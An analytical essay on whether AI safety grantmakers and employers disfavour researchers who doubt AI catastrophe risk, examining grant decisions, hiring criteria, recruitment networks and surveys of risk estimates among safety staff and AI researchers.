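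Published scores would make bias against doubters easier to detect, since outsiders could see whether sceptics with good scores went unfunded. But the scores themselves can depend on the funder's beliefs. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that removed a tenth of the risk would score 20,000 micro-dooms with a grantmaker who puts the total risk at 20%, but only 100 with one who puts it at 0.1%. The manager has since concluded that such estimates are very difficult and that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement.

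Green-Lowe also argued that grantmakers prefer research to advocacy because most of them have research backgrounds, and estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. His group had lost its funding, which gave him an interest in blaming the funders' tastes. But Muehlhauser had said something similar in November 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had mostly paid for training people and for basic knowledge, rather than for campaigns for particular measures, because it was unsure how large the risk was and what could reduce it.

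The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) choices fit this explanation less well. Its 2025 round recommended about $2.9 million for three groups that do political work: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. SFF's evaluators were evidently willing to fund political work, so they probably had another reason for refusing CAIP. One evaluator told Green-Lowe that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to "what DC people told me". If several funders asked the same people, a poor reputation in Washington could have led to several refusals.

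### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

PauseAI US wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. It lobbies Congress and organises protests, some outside AI companies' offices. In late 2024 it was looking for $150,000 to cover its costs until the middle of 2025.

Its director, Holly Elmore, says that Open Philanthropy gave "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not considering a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy, and that its real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests. This is one side's account, so it is weak evidence of the funder's motive. Muehlhauser has written that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk is a lack of political will. But he also thinks most concrete progress comes from people who work for years behind the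 scenes. A funder who holds that view could consider a pause campaign useful and still prefer to fund quieter work.

Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common charitable funders exclude PauseAI US because it is political. The group has found money from other sources. Elmore began as an individual organiser, funded by gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from private donors and a grant from Lightspeed Grants, which distributed Tallinn's money. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, supports both PauseAI US and its international counterpart, according to Elmore. One forum user gave a bitcoin, then worth about $90,000.

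The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made PauseAI US several "speculation grants", which it pays before a full evaluation, but gave it nothing in the main 2024 round. Elmore had not expected this, and the group was left with only enough money to last until the end of that year. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Zvi Mowshowitz as one of the evaluators. He believes that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill everyone, so he is unlikely to have thought PauseAI US too worried. Neither PauseAI US nor ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, appears in SFF's published recommendations for 2025, but they may not have applied.

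The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants AI development stopped, has raised far more. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave it about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, although the site's own check could not verify the record. MIRI mainly did technical research then. Since about 2022, it has focused on warning about the race to build superintelligent AI, as MIRI (2025) explained in an appeal to donors.

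The appeal was MIRI's first in six years and aimed to raise $6 million by the end of December 2025. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF matched $1.6 million of it. In early 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI credits Moskovitz by name and mentions neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, so the gift may not show what Coefficient Giving's staff would recommend. It does show that the main donor behind Coefficient Giving's grants will fund one of the most alarmed groups in the field to warn people about AI.

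SFF's support for MIRI depended heavily on who was judging. Its 2025 round had a main panel of six evaluators and two specialised panels of three, one on freedom and one on fairness. The freedom panel accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, and the main panel for $46,000. The main panel's two members from MIRI presumably recused themselves, but the other four could still have recommended more. With three different people on the freedom panel, MIRI might have received very little. A sceptic rejected in such a round may also have been unlucky with the panel.

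### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few fields, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones for the time being. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees. It didn't publish a full list of the fields, but forum users named work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally).

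In a long discussion with forum users, Moskovitz said "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons for the decision, because controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence. For example, many people in San Francisco disliked him because they believed he had supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 his foundation had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had once proposed giving money to an independent body that would choose the grants, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. He therefore stopped funding work that he had little conviction about and that was likely to cause him the most trouble.

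Moskovitz was still concerned about AI and wanted to concentrate more of his effort on AI safety. His reasoning does not depend on what an applicant thinks about AI doom. A quiet researcher who doubts it would cause him less trouble than a believer who blocks the entrance to an AI company, but a sceptic who enjoys provoking people might be refused for the same reason as that believer. Based on what Habryka told him about Open Philanthropy's staff, Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

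Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it was the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work. Muehlhauser thought this made little difference. He wrote that the restriction was much narrower than critics claimed and that his team had consistently found other donors for such work. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but after years of searching the team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend.

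Habryka thought the restriction mattered a great deal. The other donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, as Muehlhauser acknowledged, so founders had a strong incentive not to work with the political right. Habryka also believed that Muehlhauser's team seldom met the people who could do this work well, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. If he was right, the restriction helped cause the shortage of good projects that Muehlhauser gave as a reason not to worry about the restriction. Fear of refusal could cause a similar shortage of good sceptical proposals.

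Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed over whether Good Ventures supplied 95% of the money partly because they were counting different things. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so other donors would have had to fund about three $10 million projects a year to reach 5% of the total. Muehlhauser wrote that his side of the organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year. That could be a small share of all giving but a large share of AI policy funding, and Habryka admitted that he knew less about AI policy than about the rest.

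The political limits have since loosened. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and was open to funding research on digital minds. SFF had also recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank.

### The charge of closeness to AI companies

Pause campaigners have long suspected that funders protect the AI companies. The charge reached a wider audience in autumn 2026, around the time of Anthropic's share listing. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accuses the effective altruism movement of growing too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and calls on "humanists" to lead instead. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*,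 describes Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation and warns that the listing will bring the movement billions of dollars.

Some of the funders' ties to AI companies are public. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and has also invested in Anthropic. Other people evaluate SFF applications, but he decides how much weight each evaluator's opinion gets and can adjust the final amounts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to the president of a major AI company. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he mentioned the marriage when explaining why he was leaving Open Philanthropy. He no longer did much grantmaking, and thought the organization would benefit if people were clearer about his role in its funding decisions.

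Ties to AI companies could make a funder reluctant to support a pause, but they are a less obvious reason to reject researchers who doubt AI doom. An AI company generally gains when respected researchers argue that its products won't kill anyone, though a company that advertises its caution may also gain from some fear. If these ties strongly influenced grants, doubters should win grants more easily than campaigners for a ban.

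Coefficient Giving does not appear to have replied directly to Williams. Muehlhauser had responded to similar suspicions in 2024, writing that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions. He added that groups his organisation supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. Some readers doubted how often grantees criticized the companies, so he posted examples that a colleague had collected. He then corrected the list because it included journalists at the news site Vox's Future Perfect section, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is stronger evidence against the charge, because MIRI wants to stop the work that much of Anthropic's value depends on.

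### Telling the explanations apart

Funders who refuse alarmed or political groups may prefer moderate views, research, a safe reputation or people they already know. Each preference would produce a different pattern in the applications and would affect researchers who doubt AI doom differently.

| Funders prefer | What their records should show | Effect on doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate views | The most alarmed and the most sceptical do worst, even with similar proposals | They lose money because of their beliefs |
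| Research | Doubters' studies do better than believers' campaigns | Those who do research benefit |
| A safe reputation | Good Ventures declines controversial projects that less prominent donors accept | It depends on their manner and their politics |
| Familiar people | Applicants the grantmakers know do better, whatever they believe | Outsiders lose, but insiders do not |

Funders who preferred moderate views would still be biased against doubters, because they would penalise people on both sides of their own opinion. PauseAI US's trouble with Open Philanthropy is consistent with such a preference, but MIRI's $10 million is not, at least for Moskovitz himself.

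MIRI's history is also a rough test of whether funders prefer research, because MIRI switched from research to public warnings but was alarmed both before and after. Open Philanthropy's known grants to MIRI ended in 2020, about two years before the switch, so the switch does not explain why they stopped. Moskovitz's gift came well after the switch. CAIP's case is better evidence that funders prefer research, because Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas and doubted its lobbying. But a funder can want advocacy and still think a particular group is bad at it.

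Moskovitz's own statements are evidence that concern about reputation affects funding decisions. Coefficient Giving's records could show how much his concerns matter. If its staff judged a project worth funding and only Good Ventures declined it, the reason probably lay with Moskovitz. If the staff never recommended the project to anyone, his preferences could still be the cause, since staff may not investigate projects they expect him to dislike.

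Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruism's money increasingly goes to the movement's own members. One refusal reported by Green-Lowe might fit this pattern. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years' experience of public advocacy, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks about an AI safety communications project and was then refused without a detailed explanation. But Habryka had known Open Philanthropy's staff for years, and he says it still stopped paying for everything his organisation did apart from LessWrong. One forum user also noted that much of Open Philanthropy's money for technical research went to people outside the main existential risk community, often through open calls.

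Funders could test themselves more directly by giving grantmakers invented proposals that differed in only one detail, such as the applicant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe (0.1%, 10% or 90%) or whether the money was for a study or a campaign. If 40 grantmakers each scored ten proposals, the 400 scores could reveal a large bias, though perhaps not a small one. The proposals would have to come from fictitious strangers, so the test could not show how much grantmakers favour people they know.

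## How AI safety organisations screen applicants

The people who judge grant proposals were themselves selected through a process that may have favoured those who already feared AI. Any such bias matters because a small number of grantmakers control a lot of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

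Employers could put doubters at a disadvantage by asking applicants what they believe about AI risk. They could also ask about commitment to a mission, which doubters may find harder to show, or recruit mostly through people they already know, who may think alike.

### What employers ask for

Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, which closed in May 2026, advertised jobs dealing with global catastrophic risks (GCR) from AI and biotechnology. Google DeepMind was hiring for its AGI safety team in 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a similar job, and Anthropic runs a fellowship in AI safety research. Redwood Research and METR (2026) recruit for independent research groups. MATS, a fellowship that trains new safety researchers, accepts about 4–7% of applicants. The table gives these organisations' wording on motivation, mission or risk.

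| Employer and role | Wording |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, safety team | "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" and that it creates "potentially existential risks" |
| OpenAI, misalignment researcher | "Already are thinking about these problems night and day" |
| Anthropic, fellow | "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" |
| Coefficient Giving, grantmaker | "motivated to work on catastrophic risks" |
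| MATS, fellow | "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" |
| Redwood Research, all roles | "A deep interest in AI safety and mitigating potential risks" |
| METR, infrastructure engineer | "Familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" (optional) |

None of these employers asks for a p(doom) in its published criteria. Google DeepMind comes closest to a test of belief, under the heading "Mission alignment". Someone who puts the risk at 1% could still fit the description, since it presents AGI as something that only "might" come soon and the risks as only "potentially" existential. But a person who is sure that AGI is a century away, or that an AI takeover is impossible, doesn't fit it. The team acknowledges "significant disagreement" among its members about the details and the best plan, but not about whether there is a problem.

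Google DeepMind encourages applicants to write one paragraph on why they would suit the team and another on why they want to join, giving their real reasons in blunt language. The team finds mission alignment hard to judge from a CV, so it asks people with no obvious experience of work on extreme risks to explain why they want to move into that work. A doubter who has already worked in AI safety may therefore face less questioning about motives than a newcomer.

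In other respects the DeepMind team could suit a sceptic. It sees its main role as producing evidence to settle factual disagreements, such as whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. For example, it studied when training a model on its own written reasoning is risky, instead of only building demonstrations of such training going wrong. OpenAI puts more emphasis on demonstrations. Its researcher would "craft compelling, reality-anchored demos" of AI systems going wrong and then turn them into repeatable tests. Those tests could show that a failure is rare, but someone who expected that result might not want to spend years looking for failures.

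Anthropic's wording varies by role. An advertisement for research engineers on its Alignment Science team describes someone who cares about making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless". Many people who dismiss AI takeover could sincerely say they care about that. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it welcomed newcomers with "unique perspectives" who could show a genuine commitment to, or interest in, safe AI. It now asks for fellows who are motivated to reduce catastrophic risks. This affects permanent jobs too, because Anthropic has offered full-time posts to more than 40% of previous fellows.

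Coefficient Giving also asks for different things in different teams. Its catastrophic-risk grantmakers should be able to find the best arguments for and against a claim and "skeptically evaluate" it, but they must also put the mission first. The advert for *Communications Officer, AI* says people are happiest in such jobs when they are "genuinely bought into what we're trying to achieve", though they need not agree with everything the organisation does. For *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which closed in August 2026, Coefficient Giving asks for people who want to influence AI policy and values "independent judgment" about AI's abilities and risks, but it doesn't ask for a motive connected with catastrophe. Someone who doubts AI doom but cares about AI policy for other reasons would find it much easier to apply to that team.

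METR's work requires the least agreement in advance, because its stated purpose is to find out "whether frontier AI models pose a significant threat to humanity". METR tells applicants that it is open about its results, "especially when they may go against the grain". Its infrastructure engineer role requires at least eight years' experience of cloud computing but no background in AI safety. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* asks whether applicants understand how a project fits the organisation's mission, for example whether its results will apply to future models. A sceptic could answer that question well. Still, METR's *Careers* describes the work as tracking "AI risk from loss of control", and people who see no such risk are unlikely to apply.

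### How a mission test can work as a belief test

An employer can filter out doubters without asking anyone about AI risk. Suppose half of the qualified applicants for a job are worried about AI and half are doubters. If 90% of the worried applicants but only 30% of the doubters convince the interviewers that they care about the mission, three-quarters of those who pass will be worried.

Tests of an applicant's commitment to the mission affect some doubters more than others. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% can pass honestly, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible will struggle to explain why they chose the career. The tests are hardest on people who want to work in AI safety to find out whether the field's concerns are justified, because they may care deeply about the question without being committed to the usual answer.

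MATS tells prospective applicants that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risks, and that they should already be familiar with models of those risks. But it has slightly broadened the motivation it asks for. In about 2023, it described its ideal applicant as someone who wanted a career in alignment research, particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk. By January 2026, it asked only for "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research". That could include someone who wants to make chatbots safer for teenagers, though few MATS mentors may work on that.

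Motivation may matter less than those criteria suggest. MATS said that in one 2025 round it judged applications mainly on research experience and answers to questions set by the mentors. In part of the summer 2024 application, ten of the 18 mentors set questions. Some were about applicants' experience or proposals for follow-up research, and others were conceptual questions about alignment. An answer to a conceptual question can reveal whether an applicant accepts the case for AI doom, but a well-argued objection might impress a mentor more than a dutiful summary. No published data show which kind of answer does better.

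### Recruitment through people already in the field

Social networks can exclude doubters even if every interviewer is fair, because applicants have to hear about a job and find people to vouch for them. Coefficient Giving advertised its 2026 hiring round on the EA Forum, whose readers are much more likely than the general public to worry about AI. It also pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires, and people mostly refer people they know.

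Training programmes and employers also send people to one another. MATS looks for "credible references" and advises applicants to connect with the AI alignment community. Its mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Redwood Research, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Redwood directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and to the Astra Fellowship, which is run by Constellation. METR uses Constellation's Berkeley offices. A critic of the field who knew nobody at these organisations could still apply, but would probably have weaker references than someone who had spent a summer working with them.

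However, these employers do accept applications from strangers, and MATS said in its latest call that it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook. They are also short of candidates. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* reports that its author was the only person still under consideration when Coefficient Giving offered the job, mainly because few people apply. This shortage gives employers a strong reason to hire capable sceptics, but they may seldom get the chance if most of the people who see their advertisements or want the job already share their outlook.

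The best data on grantmakers' backgrounds come from a census published in 2025 by Jason Green-Lowe, former head of the Center for AI Policy. It covered AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Green-Lowe checked their LinkedIn profiles and employer biographies, and found nobody who had made grants for a charity or foundation outside effective altruism. Six people had held other roles in the wider charity world. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, probably raising money, three had been team leaders or front-line staff, and two had briefly done work that seemed unrelated to grants. Green-Lowe had also estimated that these teams had four people who worked in an academic style for every political advocate.

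Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Several people suggested corrections, none of which changed the main finding. However, short online biographies can leave out old jobs, and Green-Lowe had a grievance because all five funders had refused to support the Center for AI Policy. The census also left out staff who worked on other causes, such as a Longview grantmaker who had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation. It predates the 2026 hiring rounds.

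The census is good evidence that these funders hired mostly from a small professional circle, but it recorded people's jobs, not their opinions. Someone who has spent a whole career in effective altruist organisations may doubt AI doom, and a newcomer from a conventional foundation may be very afraid of AI. Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire outsiders mainly for their skill in running grant competitions and their knowledge of politics. Hiring them might also bring in more doubters as a side effect.

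### The argument over shared values

After three researchers left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, some people concluded that safety organisations should choose their staff more carefully. Chris Leong, a regular writer on the EA Forum, argued that employers must consider what people will do after they leave, because "hiring someone or offering them an opportunity empowers them". The best-qualified candidate may use the skills, contacts and reputation gained in the job to make the problem worse. Leong also expected Epoch to have more trouble raising money after their departure, though Coefficient Giving's later grants suggest otherwise.

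Organisations have other good reasons to want staff who think the problem is real. Much safety research is hard to check from outside, so managers have to trust researchers to choose useful experiments. Google DeepMind's team believes a shared mission lets its members coordinate in ways other teams find difficult. People who think the work is pointless may also drift towards projects that interest them more, such as making models more capable.

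Leong did not want every employee to have the same opinions, and thought an employer might reasonably hire someone with opposite views who was diligent, honest, wise and responsible. Another reader doubted that an organisation could employ people with varied views and also guarantee that none of them would later speed up AI. People disagree about which actions are harmful, so an optimist may sincerely believe that an automation company is very good for the world. The reader thought Epoch must either accept that risk or hire only people who expect dangerous AI soon, which would bias its forecasts.

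A third reader replied that this left out many possible recruits, such as people who expect AI to develop slowly but still think it very dangerous. This reader thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was low, but at least one in 1,000, and that even this made acceleration unwise. An employer that wants to avoid another Mechanize could therefore ask applicants what they would do about the risk, without requiring them to think it is high. This would exclude accelerationists but admit many other doubters.

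An Epoch employee objected that screening for beliefs would create an intellectual bubble, and that the field should not rely only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Leong answered that people should listen to the best forecasters whatever they believe, but that choosing whom to fund or employ was a separate matter. However, forecasters need salaries, so funding decisions affect which forecasts are available. If donors worried about AI fund only forecasters who share their worry, there will be fewer forecasts from anyone else.

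Others thought the funders had made the mistake. One commenter argued that most effective altruists had misunderstood Epoch's values by assuming that an organisation working close to AI safety must share their concerns. On this view, funders should examine the whole organisation as well as the project it proposes. The commenter's evidence was weaker than it first seemed, because it relied on a statement that Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, had posted only that day. Sevilla replied that the views were his own and that his staff's opinions varied.

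Epoch's history also suggests that screening applicants would have had limited effect. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three founders of Mechanize, was already associate director when Epoch was first announced, so he would have helped set any test. Sevilla became more sceptical after co-founding Epoch. An employer that wants its staff to keep agreeing with it would have to keep checking their views, and researchers who knew this would have a reason to hide any change of mind.

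A commenter also worried that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their staying optimistic. Safety jobs can create the opposite incentive, since they pay well too. In 2026, METR advertised a research post at between about $286,000 and $503,000 a year.

Employers have a stronger case for requiring belief in AI doom from people who work to reduce the risk than from people who estimate it. A town building flood defences can reasonably want engineers who think that floods happen, but it shouldn't make expecting a flood a condition for hiring the hydrologists who estimate the chance of one. Grantmakers do both jobs, since they try to reduce the risk and decide which estimates of it to fund. A funder could have at least one doubter on each team review grants for research into the size of the risk.

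### Doubters who were hired or turned away

Doubters have worked at organisations that safety donors fund. A future co-founder of Mechanize said in a video on Epoch's channel that AGI was 30 to 40 years away, and David Thorstad spent three years at the Global Priorities Institute. But Epoch and the institute employed people to analyse open questions, so neither case shows how a sceptic would fare in an interview at OpenAI or with Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams.

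No one who doubts AI doom appears to have said publicly that one of these employers rejected them for their views. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because rejected applicants, like people refused grants, can't easily tell why they were turned down, and MATS rejects at least 93% of its applicants. Some successful applicants may also have hidden their doubts, and people put off by an advertisement don't apply.

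Employers could check for bias by scoring work samples before anyone reads an applicant's reasons for applying, then checking whether applicants who scored well are later rejected for their answers about the mission. MATS already does something similar when it decides which fellows may continue for another six to twelve months, as about 75% do. Reviewers assess fellows' work without knowing whose it is, although each fellow also needs a mentor's endorsement.

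## What the spread of risk estimates among safety staff shows

Some AI safety staff gave low estimates of the risk in surveys in 2020 and 2021, including one of 0.1%. Such estimates would be unexpected if employers rejected everyone who doubts AI doom. In the newest survey, of people who attended a leaders' meeting in 2026, no estimate was below 5%. Neither result is strong evidence of how employers treat doubters, because the answers also depend on who applies for jobs, who stays in them and who replies to surveys.

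### The February 2026 survey of safety leaders

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the newest figures, from people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people answered and let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%, so at most a quarter of respondents gave less than 10%. The organisers gave no response rate.

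The question covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment, so someone who put the risk from AI at 1% and the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and everything else at 4% could have answered 5%. The sample is also small. If 5% of safety leaders put the risk below 5%, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The sample was far from random because the organisers chose whom to invite. One commenter wrote that the guests were "heavily selected for belief alignment" and represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The person who ran the survey thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter listed groups that might be missing, including academic machine learning researchers, PauseAI and MIRI. The last two are more alarmed than most, so a broader guest list might have raised some of the figures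 and lowered others.

The survey gives clearer evidence about people who expect AI to develop slowly. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. In April 2025, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI also gave 2045 as his median for nearly full automation, which would have put him at the end of the range. A commenter compared these answers with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which half of the median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. Full automation is a stricter standard than 90% of jobs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

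People who worry more about human misuse of power than about AI takeover were well represented. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources to prevent people from using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. However, wanting to spend less on a problem is a much weaker position than thinking it imaginary. The commenter who criticized the guest list also suspected that memos on the organisers' reading list had influenced the answers. The person who ran the survey replied that guests' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

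### Surveys that asked for agreement instead of a probability

Severin Field ran a broader survey while on the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge programme that trains AI safety researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and that 111 (about 10%) answered. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field did not ask them for a p(doom), despite the paper's title. These are the average ratings for five of the statements.

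| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

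Everyone rated the same statements, so this compares safety researchers with others more cleanly than combining several surveys would. The safety researchers were far less likely to think the risks overstated. But only about 9% of participants worked in AI safety, and most of those came from Field's own fellowship programme. In a group that small, an average of 1.57 means that seven people answered and their ratings added up to 11. Six people who strongly disagreed and one who strongly agreed would give that total, so the group could have included an outright doubter. Their ratings for the off-switch statement added up to nine, so none of the seven can have agreed with it.

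Field also found that 63% of participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the supposed tendency of AIs to seek power. Field suggested that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, an employer that tests applicants' knowledge of AI safety would reject some doubters without asking what they believe. But people who find the arguments weak may also stop reading about them. The link was not strong either. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. A knowledge test would therefore still let many doubters through.

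AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so a response rate can't be calculated. It counted only people with current grant funding as eligible, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. It asked respondents how much they agreed with statements about AI. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which suggests that few were accelerationists.

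The company also asked participants to predict what their colleagues thought. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. Someone with moderate views could therefore feel like the only doubter even when many colleagues privately agree.

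### The surveys of 2020 and 2021

In older surveys, respondents gave probabilities, and more of the answers were low. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, including some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people, or about 38%, replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

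In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in the first question. Of the 19 respondents who said they did technical or strategic research at those organisations, only 11 (58%) gave a probability that high. Like AE Studio's participants, Bensinger overestimated how uniformly worried the field was.

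In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations to take a survey, and 75 (56%) responded. The survey asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, including through misuse and war as well as loss of control. At least half the respondents gave 10% or less; the median was 10% and the mean 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the range as 0.1% to 100%, and notes that these people had dedicated their careers to the problem.

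The table puts the surveys side by side, with the 2023 survey of AI researchers for comparison.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Median | Range | Low answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Not published | 25% | 5–95% | None below 5%; at most a quarter below 10% |
| Field, safety researchers only | About 7 | About 10% for the whole survey | No probability asked | | |
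| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 | None (open invitation) | No probability asked | | |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | 38% | 20% and 30% | About 1–99% | 8 of 19 at five organisations gave 10% or less to the first question |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 75 | 56% | 10% | 0.1–100% | At least half gave 10% or less |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 on the question compared here | About 14% for the whole survey | 5% | | 49–62% below 10%, depending on the question |

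The published results of the surveys of safety staff don't include the number of people who answered below 1%, a group that includes the firmest doubters. The range reported by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett shows that at least one person did so in 2020.

### AI researchers in general

The 2023 figures come from the large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. AI researchers were therefore less worried than safety staff, but many gave estimates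 that would be normal in a safety organisation.

More recent evidence is less direct. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The institute reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, not far below the share of alignment researchers who supported a pause or slowdown in 2024. Ordinary AI researchers may have moved towards the safety field's position since then. If so, a safety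 employer in 2026 can find worried applicants much more easily.

Suppose that 55% of AI researchers put the risk below 10% but only 25% of safety staff do. If safety organisations drew their applicants at random from AI researchers, they would have to be nearly four times as likely to hire an applicant whose estimate was 10% or higher as one whose estimate was lower, which would be a severe penalty for low estimates. But people choose which jobs to apply for, and if the applicants already had the same opinions as the staff, there would be no penalty at all. Comparing staff with AI researchers in general cannot show which of these is the case.

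### What hiring does to the spread of opinion

The problem can be stated exactly. Let p be a person's estimate of the risk. Let f(p) be the distribution of estimates among applicants, and h(p) the chance that an applicant with estimate p gets a job. The distribution among the people hired is then

s(p) = f(p)h(p) / ∫ f(q)h(q) dq

The integral in the denominator adds up everyone hired, so the shares sum to 100%. A survey of new staff can measure s(p), which depends on the product of f(p) and h(p), but it cannot measure either of them separately. The same formula works for grants if h(p) is the chance of getting funded.

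An employer with a strict belief test hires nobody whose risk estimate is below some threshold. If the threshold is 5%, none of its staff will have been below 5% when hired, however many such people apply. A single employee who was at 1% when hired proves that the employer had no such test or did not apply it reliably. The wide spread of estimates in the 2020 and 2021 surveys therefore counts against a strict test across the whole field. It is weaker evidence about any one employer, because the person at 0.1% may have worked somewhere unusually open to doubters.

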